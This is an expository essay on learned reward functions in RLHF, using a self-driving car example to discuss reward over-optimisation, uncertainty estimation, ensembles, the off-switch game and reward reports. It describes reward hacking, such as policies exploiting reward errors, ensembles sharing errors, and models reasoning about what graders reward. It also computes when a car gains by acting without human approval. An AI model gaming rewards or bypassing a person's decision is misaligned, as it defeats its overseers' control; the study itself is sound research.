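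*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a reward is wrong only about outputs that are improbable at the start, training on it for a limited time leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. But the highest starting probability for which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with training time. In one case (an error of 1, feature vectors of length 1 and a tolerance of 1%), it is about one in a million for one unit of training time and about four in a hundred billion for two. These are sufficient conditions in a simplified model, and real training may tolerate higher starting probabilities. For the car, this means that brief training on the flawed reward may do no harm, and that good behaviour early on is no evidence of how the car will behave after longer training.

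Staying close to the reference policy also preserves its faults and rules out behaviour that is much better. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that maximising a reward is attractive because it can go beyond what people already know how to do. If the reference policy never takes a safe short cut, a tight limit on departures from that policy keeps the car from finding it.

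### Asking about the policy's own behaviour

Another remedy is to train the policy a little, collect comparisons of what it now does, and fit the reward again. In the car example, after training with λ at 0.25, almost every new pair would include a trip along the hard shoulder. The stakeholder would see the mistake as soon as the developer showed her such a trip and explained the risk.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of preference collection and training. In each round, a gold reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and much smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, with fresh comparisons, the score stayed positive at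 that distance. Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked better than using only the latest comparisons or combining the reward models from different rounds.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. The developer should therefore keep the original policy and discard the one that learned to use the hard shoulder.

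New comparisons correct only the reward errors that the policy's behaviour has already exposed. The next round of training may produce another trip that the reward function rates too highly, and the stakeholder can't reject bad behaviour until the policy has produced it. This does little harm with text or in a simulator, but on a public road a safety driver would have to step in, or the car could crash. In the experiment, the gold model also labelled every comparison by a fixed standard, whereas a stakeholder may tire, change her mind or have no preference.

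### The reply that only decisions matter

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the preference data lead to the same decision, and an optimist can say the same of errors in the reward. If the only choice is between staying parked and the 90/10 trip, the decision is the same whether a crash has a reward of −5,000 or −9,990.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality across 12 simulated control tasks. According to Shang and colleagues, this can happen because an output with a learned reward below the current average generally doesn't gain probability, so it usually makes no difference whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is an output that is actually among the best, because the policy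 then misses it.

Some reward errors can speed up learning. If a policy starts out more likely to choose a mediocre option than the best one, scoring the mediocre option too low can steer the policy away from it. This supports the idea that lenient driving rewards help a beginner that would otherwise stay parked, but it doesn't answer Knox and colleagues' objection that the problem should be fixed in the training method.

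There is evidence that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how well it works in training, so high accuracy is less reassuring than it seems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how well the same models worked in practice. For training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that some reward models scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but did worse in PPO training, because they were poorly matched to the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Shang and colleagues devised accuracy scores that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

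If only decisions matter, anyone who claims the reward is good enough has to specify the starting policy, the training method and the environment as well as the reward. The reward that gives the hard shoulder 12 points leads to perfect decisions in a town with no motorway, because the car picks the better of the available roads. A developer who tests it there will find no regret, but the car will take the hard shoulder the first time it reaches a motorway.

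## Ways to represent uncertainty about the reward, and whether they can be trusted

The learned reward in the hard-shoulder example gave 12 points to trips the stakeholder had never compared with anything. That number was a guess, but it looked no different from the well-supported values for the motorway and the back road. A developer could instead keep several candidate rewards, or a range of values for each trip, and make the car careful wherever the candidates differ or the range is wide. This protects the stakeholder only if the candidates differ, or the ranges are wide, for trips the preference data don't cover.

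### What an even prediction can mean

A reward model's prediction that a stakeholder has a 50% chance of picking a ferry over the usual road can have different causes. She may never have been asked about ferries, or she may have compared the two many times and picked each about half the time. The answers may also come from many passengers, half of whom prefer the ferry and half the road. More answers will probably change the prediction if it reflects ignorance about her preferences, but not if it reflects noise in her choices or disagreement between people.

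*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's reward is. It separates ignorance from noise by putting an interval around each score. Suppose the ferry and the road have equal scores. If each score could be off by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 45% to 55% chance that she picks the ferry, so further answers will hardly change the prediction. If each could be off by 2, the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

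This approach assumes that all the answers come from a single fixed reward and that only the choices are random. If many passengers supply the answers, it treats their disagreement as noise in one person's choices, and the interval can be narrow even though no passenger is close to indifferent.

### A probability for each candidate reward

Bayesian methods give every candidate reward a probability. They start from a *prior*, the probabilities before any data, and multiply each one by how probable the stakeholder's answer would be if that candidate were correct. They then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

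Suppose a crash returns either −50 or −9,990, with equal prior probabilities, and the stakeholder chooses to stay parked rather than take the 90/10 trip. If a crash returns −50, the trip is worth 4 points more than staying parked, so the Bradley–Terry model gives her answer a probability of 1.8%. If a crash returns −9,990, her answer is practically certain. This one answer raises the probability that a crash returns −9,990 from 50% to 98%.

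*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a reward function that an engineer has written by hand, treating it as evidence about what she wants rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava to reach the target.

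Their key assumption is that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The posterior probability of a candidate list of weights w is then proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w · φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, and φ lists the feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, for a robot that follows Alice's written reward in the training environment. β represents how good a designer she is assumed to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) is necessary because some candidates give high scores to all behaviour, so a high score from one of them is not evidence for it.

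The training environment contains no lava, so the total for lava is zero whatever reward Alice writes. Two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava therefore get the same factor. If the prior gave weights of −10, 0 and 10 a probability of one third each, so does the posterior. The missing penalty in Alice's reward doesn't affect these probabilities, which is right because she never considered whether to penalize lava.

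Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead approximate it, either by using a random sample of those rewards or by treating the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

The test used grid maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps of dirt and grass. The robot sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned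 on those labels with a weighted sum of the raw readings.

The posterior depends on the features in a similar way when the data are comparisons. *RewardUQ* includes a Bayesian method for rewards that are weighted sums of features, in which the uncertainty of an option with features z is

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

H is a table, and each comparison adds to its values according to how much the two options differed on each feature. Suppose the features are time saved and time at sea, and the uncertainty about a unit of either starts at 1. After 99 comparisons between roads that differ by one unit of time saved, the uncertainty is 0.1 for a unit of time saved and still 1 for a unit of time at sea. The formula therefore shows that the comparisons gave no information about time at sea. But if the developer left time at sea out of the features, the formula treats the ferry as a fast road, with an uncertainty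 of 0.1 per unit of time saved.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values would be unlikely to express what Alice wants.

### Several networks in place of one

Computing an exact posterior is infeasible for a large neural network, so developers usually train an *ensemble* of several reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from different random numbers. They use the average of the models' scores as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They expect the comparisons to make the scores similar for familiar options, while scores for unfamiliar options depend on where each model started. Versions that need less compute share one large network and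 retrain only a small part of it for each member, or randomly switch off some of its units.

The ensemble members' scores need a common zero before they can be compared. Preference data don't fix the zero, so two models can agree on every comparison and still score the same response 5 points apart. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lowest or median score is then meaningless. It adds a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same.

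A developer can also leave out probabilities and keep the feasible set, which is every reward function of the assumed form that fits the answers. This avoids choosing a prior and presenting an arbitrary probability as knowledge. But the rewards can't be averaged without weights, and a single implausible one can determine a cautious decision. If one reward function in the set assigns −1,000,000 to taking the ferry, a car that plans for the worst case will never board it, however implausible that value is.

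### A spread of scores for each outcome

All of these methods represent uncertainty about which reward is right. *Distributional preference learning* instead gives each outcome a spread of scores that shows how much its value varies with information missing from the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information *hidden context*. It can be who answered, what instructions they had, or what mood they were in.

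They prove that standard reward learning combines hidden contexts by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each wins against the others, rather than by their average value. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families and don't want to read about grants for poorer students. If 80 students in 100 lose 1 point from seeing this information and the other 20 gain 50, showing it is worth 9.2 points on average. But showing it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the learned reward ranks it below leaving the information out.

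In one version of the method, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and training minimizes

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

when someone prefers A to B, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people keep disagreeing about an option that has a high average score, a large σ explains their answers better than a small one. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

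Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless one, but hid which criterion each annotator had used. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, and 77% with only the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% when the data were mixed, so the method detected that information was missing.

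They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The cautious rule uses the score that only 1% of the predicted spread falls below.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
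|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of rewards made results slightly worse until the researchers used the spread to score answers more cautiously. The mean-and-standard-deviation version showed the same pattern, with 30.5% for the average and 20.3% for the cautious rule. The test covered only how the reward model ranked prepared answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

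Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method doesn't model uncertainty caused by limited data. Even with unlimited answers, the spread for the ferry would still be wide if passengers disagreed about the sea. A narrow spread for the hard shoulder would not mean that anyone had been asked about it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, represents disagreement with a mixture of complete reward functions. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper proves that a fairly small mixture can come close to this match. But infinitely many mixtures fit the same shares. If half the passengers prefer the ferry to the road and half prefer music to silence, those who prefer the ferry may all want music, or all want silence. The developer therefore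 can't infer from the mixture what any one passenger wants.

By contrast, *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a spread to represent ignorance. Its method treats comparisons as votes for or against a trajectory. With a uniform prior, a trajectory that has won 3 of 4 comparisons has an estimated 67% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. After 75 wins in 100, the standard deviation is only 4 points. The method trains the agent on the average of its worst outcomes, which steers it away from rarely compared trajectories. However, a neural network has to predict the votes for trajectories not in the data, and its predictions may be poor.

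### How a car can act on several rewards

Suppose the car has two candidate rewards, each with probability one half. Both give the usual road 5 points. One gives the untested ferry 20 points because the stakeholder might love the sea, and the other gives it −8 because she might get seasick.

| Rule | Road | Ferry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 5 | 6 | Ferry |
| Highest worst case | 5 | −8 | Road |
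| Smallest possible regret | 15 | 13 | Ferry |
| Highest average minus standard deviation | 5 | −8 | Road |

The regret rule, called *minimax regret*, compares each choice with the best choice under each possible reward. Taking the road would score 15 points less than the best choice if she loves the sea, and taking the ferry would score 13 less if she gets seasick. The rule picks the ferry because its largest possible regret is smaller. Neither the worst-case rule nor minimax regret needs probabilities, so both also work with a feasible set.

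Averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward over many candidate rewards is equivalent to maximizing their mean, which is just another reward function. The car boards the ferry as it would if the developer had been certain that the value was 6. Uncertainty changes what the car does only if it uses a cautious decision rule, can learn more before deciding, or can leave the decision to someone else.

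The average also depends on the units of each reward. Suppose the return of a crash is either −50 or −9,990, again with equal probabilities. If arriving is worth 10 and staying parked 0 under both candidates, the average return of a crash is −5,020, and the car accepts at most one crash in 503 trips. If the developer instead rescales each reward so that arriving is worth 1 and crashing 0, staying parked is worth 0.833 under one candidate and 0.999 under the other. The average is then 0.916, and the car accepts at most one crash in about 12 trips.

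Both scales represent the same preferences over lotteries, so those preferences can't show which average is right. The Bradley–Terry model fixes a unit, because it ties the size of the returns to how consistently the stakeholder chooses. But it isn't clear that consistency measures how much is at stake for her.

Minimax regret depends on the units too. If the developer doubles the numbers in the reward that dislikes the ferry, the ferry's largest regret rises to 26 and the rule picks the road. The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward's zero is set. If the developer subtracts the ferry's value from both options under each reward, the ferry is worth 0 under both, and the road is worth −15 under one and 13 under the other. The road now has the lower worst case, so the rule picks the ferry.

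A worst-case rule therefore needs a reference point, and it favours that point unless something else is better under every reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. Using the robot's starting position makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using its average behaviour in training makes it fall back on that behaviour. This worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also warn that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as dangers such as lava.

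Asking avoids this loss. If the stakeholder can tell the car whether she likes the sea, it takes the ferry for 20 points if she does and the road for 5 if she doesn't. The average is 12.5 points, 6.5 more than boarding without asking, so the question is worthwhile if the time and annoyance it causes her amount to less than 6.5 points.

The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell described in 2017, applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act, switch itself off or wait for her decision. Suppose the ferry is the only way to travel, the crossing is equally likely to be worth 20 or −8, and being switched off is worth 0. Boarding at once is worth 6 on average. If the car waits, she lets it board when the crossing is worth 20 and switches it off when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth 10 on average.

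The argument assumes that she knows what is good for her. If she makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 10 − 14q, so the car does better by boarding without her approval once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. The argument also assumes that the car is uncertain. If both its rewards gave the ferry a positive value, it would gain nothing by letting her stop it, even if both were wrong. Caution and asking questions also fail if the car's uncertainty is too low. Benavoli and colleagues raise the same concern about an assistant that mistakes incomparability for carelessness.

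### Two tests of ensembles

The first systematic test on language models was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of a person and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on the labels it produced. In one set of experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

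The study compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores, which were taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for variance from the average. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, all three performed about 30% better than single reward models when the labels were correct, and 70% to 75% better when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty led to no over-optimisation, but using the average led to some when the labels were noisy.

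In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. These results support the claim that members of an ensemble disagree about at least some of their errors. But the larger model was used both to train the small models and to evaluate the results, so the evaluation would have counted any fault they learned from it as quality.

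Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons, 25 of each size for each task. For each size, they trained five versions of the base network from scratch and ran reward training five times on each. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on data similar to the training data. But when two models with different base networks each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, so disagreement within an ensemble gives some warning that a policy is moving away from the training data.

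A summarization experiment used its largest reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then compared that summary with one from the original policy. An even larger reward model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single model had picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble with a shared base network had picked it, and 90% when the ensemble's members had different base networks. Different base networks therefore help, but developers can rarely afford to train several large ones.

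The ensembles still failed in ways their members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. On the summarization task, summaries became twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made numerical errors easy to avoid. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ensembles can't fully eliminate such exploitation when their members make similar errors.

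### How an error can escape notice

Each member's error on an outcome has a part that all members share and a part of its own. Disagreement measures only the members' own parts. If the errors have the same variance and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average error of k members is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of five has 60% of the error variance of a single model, and an ensemble of a million still has 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of automatic judges. Disagreement can reveal errors specific to each judge but not an error they all share, and adding correlated judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

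This can happen with the hard shoulder. In the preference data, fast trips were also safe, so all five members of an ensemble may learn to reward speed. Suppose they give the hard-shoulder trip, whose real value is −20, scores of 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2. The average is 12 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Even the lowest score is above the motorway's 10, so the car takes the hard shoulder under any of the rules that Coste and colleagues tried, unless the variance penalty is very large.

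An ensemble's members learn from the same comparisons, have the same network design, and often share the same earlier training. If every comparison supports the view that speed is good, a different random start won't stop a model from learning it. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the options they would accept and reject, but underestimate it far from the training data. They suggest that switching off random parts of one network may fail in the same way.

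They recommend methods that measure how far an outcome is from the preference data. Such a method could warn about a trip even when all the models agree on it. But the distance also depends on which features describe the trip. If these include speed and duration but not the lane, driving on the hard shoulder looks close to driving on the motorway, and the method gives no warning.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

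Developers often judge uncertainty estimates by their *calibration*. A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each option. For example, across all the pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that people prefer the first option, people should prefer that option in about 70%. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, with pairs grouped by their predictions.

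*RewardUQ* trained several kinds of ensemble and the Bayesian method on about 62,000 comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. For the two base models examined in detail, the calibration error was below 0.1. The error of the upper and lower bounds, which measures only how far the true share falls outside them, was below 0.01. No method was best in every case, and the base model mattered more than the method. Gains shrank as models got larger, apparently because larger models were more often overconfident.

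Low errors of this kind are necessary but not very demanding. A model that gives 0 and 1 as the bounds on every probability has a bound error of zero but is useless, so *RewardUQ* also scores models on how often they are confident and right. An average over a benchmark can also hide a rare, serious mistake. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 99% of pairs but certain and wrong about the remaining 1%, its calibration error is about 0.01, well within the reported range. Optimisation can then make that 1% the usual case, as it did in the hard shoulder example. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out tests in which a policy trains against the reward, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates stay reliable during such training.

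Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that calibration can fail on new problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines models that score the steps of a mathematical solution by the chance that it will end in a correct answer. Before correction, these models consistently overestimated that chance, especially for weaker language models. The paper's own correction removed most of the bias, but standard corrections performed poorly for some of the models on competition problems unlike those used for calibration.

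Mathematical answers can be checked, so a developer can measure the success rate on new problems and correct the scores again. With preferences, only the stakeholder can do the checking. If the car's questions cover only trips on which its candidate rewards disagree, she will never be asked about the hard shoulder, because the five models agree about it. The developer therefore also needs to show her a random sample of the trained car's trips, including those on which the candidate rewards agree.

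## What a report on a learned reward should state

After a developer fits a reward to a passenger's answers and trains a car on it, others will want to know how good the reward is. They may be colleagues who hope to reuse it, a regulator, or the passenger. Developers usually report an accuracy figure.

### What developers report now

Accuracy is how often the reward scores the preferred option higher in comparisons held out of training. Developers of language models also report accuracy on public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) has a chosen and a rejected answer for each of its prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. In the harder *RewardBench 2*, most of the 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in its first results averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

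These scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, which are mostly about correctness. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer, and the label counted only if they agreed. For precise instructions, a program checked whether the answer complied. These methods are a sensible way to test skills, but they provide little evidence of how a particular stakeholder would trade one good quality against another.

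One part of the benchmark tests whether a reward introduces preferences between equally correct answers. It has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red is as correct as green. A reward does well if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers. This part tests indifference, but no part of the benchmark tests incomparability. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the indifference test from its reported results because its judges had to pick a single best answer.

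How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how it is used. Across 113 reward models, average scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with results when the models were used to pick the best of 16 answers. But in reinforcement learning, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* went with worse results after training.

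Papers on open models often give more detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on an NVIDIA language model, names the preference datasets behind its reward model and reports that model's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model and reports the reward during training, the score on other prompts and the answer length. A reader has to consult *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) to find out whose preferences that reward expresses. It drew partly on preference data pooled from eight sources.

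The largest companies also publish system cards, which describe tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 summarizes tests of dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* includes investigations of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. These tests show how the trained model behaves, but not which human judgements its training was based on.

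Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, looked for information about preference data in public documents on six model families from five companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their preference data well in 2022 and 2023, but later described it in much less detail or not at all. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how the companies used human comparisons, if they used any. Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities and the growing use of labels produced by AI.

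AI companies are also reporting less in general. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the drop, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse.

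### A template from 2022

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for any system that optimizes something and learns from data. It has six parts:

- who runs the system, and during which period
- what it optimizes, and why
- whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions
- how the developers built the reward and measured its components
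- how they evaluated the system
- when they will review it

"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" recommends that developers keep revising the report after release, because a system can change its environment. A routing program, for example, may send so many drivers down a short cut that it causes a traffic jam. The paper's examples include a traffic-control project and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The BlenderBot 3 example includes the question of which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline.

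The template has no field for comparisons that people were never asked to make or for options a person couldn't compare. The table separates published recommendations from additions that are only inferences from the evidence on learned rewards.

| What to state | Published recommendation | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences, and when | Stakeholders, and the dates when the reward is in use (Gilbert and colleagues) | The date of the answers, and the affected people nobody asked |
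| Which comparisons | How the developer collected and filtered the data, and any sampling bias (Gilbert and colleagues) | The rule for choosing pairs, in enough detail for someone else to draw more |
| "Cannot compare" | Whether the developer discarded data (Gilbert and colleagues) | Separate counts of "equal", "cannot compare" and conflicting answers, and what became of each |
| Assumed form | How the developer built the reward and scaled its terms (Gilbert and colleagues) | The features, the discount factor and the assumed model of how people choose |
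| Contested comparisons | None | The share of relevant pairs that the rewards fitting the answers rank in opposite orders |
| Results under optimisation | Known failures and unexpected behaviour (Gilbert and colleagues); benchmark scores read in the context of the training setup (*RewardBench 2*) | The stakeholder's verdict on a random sample of the trained policy's behaviour |
| When the claim lapses | Review dates, events that trigger an update, and a log of changes (Gilbert and colleagues) | Conditions that suspend the claim until someone repeats the tests |

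### Why each item matters

"Aligned with human preferences" may mean aligned with the developer's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's own judgement from those who supply evidence and those who have authority to decide. Chalkidis recounts that in 2022 OpenAI selected about 40 contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic did not filter its annotators by agreement. A report should state which approach the developer took. It should also state when the preferences were collected, because people's preferences change, and Lambert points out that they can drift even during labelling.

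The choice of pairs can move a reward's score from −1 to 1, as in the driving example. If a developer describes how the pairs were drawn, a critic can draw different ones.

The companies' early papers show how preference data can lose the cases in which annotators had no clear preference. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark ties and then dropped the tied pairs, and Anthropic also dropped pairs with the weakest preference the scale allowed. Meta's lowest category for Llama 2 was "negligibly better/unsure", so even someone with the raw data can't tell a slight preference from an inability to choose. *Omni-Reward* (2025), in which three doctoral students labelled every example, discarded 15% of the examples because the students' preferences conflicted. Those examples may have been the hardest to compare, and a test on the rest can't show how a reward treats them. *PrivacyAlign*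 (2026) is more informative because it gives the number of annotators per prompt (two to six, averaging 2.47) and lists what each of them recorded.

The report should state the form assumed for the reward function, because people's answers alone may never reveal that a feature is missing, such as the bends that made one passenger carsick. It should also state the share of comparisons on which rewards that fit the answers disagree, which shows how much the answers leave open within that form. For a large neural network, nobody can list every reward that fits the data, so a developer would have to count disagreements within an ensemble. That count may be too low, because the members can share an error.

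Results under optimisation depend on the starting policy, the training method and how far the policy moved, so a report should describe all three. It should also describe the sample of behaviour that the stakeholder judged. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. It warns that counting such passages is a poor way to measure the problem, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

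Finally, a claim should lapse when its assumptions fail, even between scheduled reviews, because the car could reach its first level crossing the week after a review.

### What 150 agreements prove

Suppose the developer draws 150 pairs of trips at random, keeps them out of the fitting, and finds that the stakeholder ranks every pair as the reward does. If the reward really disagrees with her on a share p of such pairs, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

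p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02.

A reward that disagrees with her on more than 2% of pairs would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, which is what "below 2% with 95% confidence" means. This is standard statistics, and the calculations for the car that follow are this section's own. One disagreement in 150 pairs would raise the limit to about 3.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a disagreement.

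The pairs have to be independent. Ranking 18 trips produces 153 pairs, but these are much weaker evidence than 150 pairs drawn separately, because they all come from the same 18 trips. The developer also can't try many rewards and report only the one that passes. If 20 rewards each disagree with her on 2% of pairs, and each is tested on its own 150 pairs, there is a 63% chance that at least one matches her on all 150.

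Even a properly conducted test covers only pairs drawn the same way as the test pairs. In the hard-shoulder example, 1% of the reference policy's trips used the hard shoulder, so about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such trip. The learned reward gets all of these pairs wrong, yet it would pass the test about 5% of the time. If only one trip in 10,000 used the hard shoulder, it would pass 97% of the time.

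The limit also does not account for how serious a disagreement is. If the reward's worst mistake loses the stakeholder 1 point, a 2% disagreement rate means an average loss of at most 0.02 points per choice. If its worst mistake is to prefer a certain crash (−9,990) to a safe arrival (10), the same rate allows an average loss of 200 points. Guaranteeing an average loss below 1 point in the second case would require a disagreement rate below one in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 comparisons without a disagreement.

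Sampling dangerous situations separately takes less work. If the developer draws 150 pairs only from trips with a substantial risk of a crash, the 2% limit applies to those trips, however rare they are in normal use. But the developer has to know which situations are dangerous. Another 150 pairs that include the trained car's own trips may reveal dangerous situations that nobody thought of.

### A sample report

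The following report uses invented figures for the passenger who has no settled preference about some crash risks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and date | One adult passenger, March 2026. Nobody asked cyclists, residents or other drivers. |
| Comparisons | 20 questions about crash risk, chosen to find her limits, and 40 about time and tolls. A separate test used 155 random pairs of trips from the car's logs. |
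| "Cannot compare" | She could answer "equal" or "cannot compare". She can't rank staying parked against trips with a crash risk between one in 1,000 and one in 100. |
| Form of the reward | A weighted sum of arrival, minutes, tolls and crashes, without discounting. It assumes that she ranks gambles by expected return, and it leaves out comfort and noise. |
| Return of a crash | −9,990, with arriving at 10 and staying parked at 0. Her answers allow any value from −9,990 to −990. The developer chose the most cautious. |
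| Agreement | She could not compare 5 of the 155 test pairs, and the reward matches her on the other 150. With 95% confidence, it disagrees with her on less than 2% of the pairs that she can rank and that come from the same logs. |
| Contested comparisons | 40 of 1,000 random pairs of planned trips. She says she can't rank 31 of them, and nobody has asked her about the other 9. |
| Under optimisation | In simulation, an early version used the hard shoulder on 13% of trips, and she rejected this. After retraining, she compared 150 random trips with the reference policy's choices and agreed with the reward each time. Nobody has tested the car on public roads. |
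| The claim lapses | In September 2026, or earlier if the car meets a type of road missing from the logs, the training method changes, or she changes her mind about an acceptable risk. |

The word "aligned" alone would leave out the information in the table. With the table, a buyer in a town with level crossings can see that the claim doesn't cover them, and a cyclist can object that she wasn't consulted. If there is room for only one line, "compatible with one passenger's answers as of March 2026, on the kinds of trips tested" is more accurate than "aligned".

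### Cost and false confidence

Reporting all this should add little to what developers already spend, because much of the table records decisions they have already made, such as whom they asked and what they did with ties. At half a minute each, 150 comparisons of short trips take 75 minutes. Meta, by contrast, collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away.

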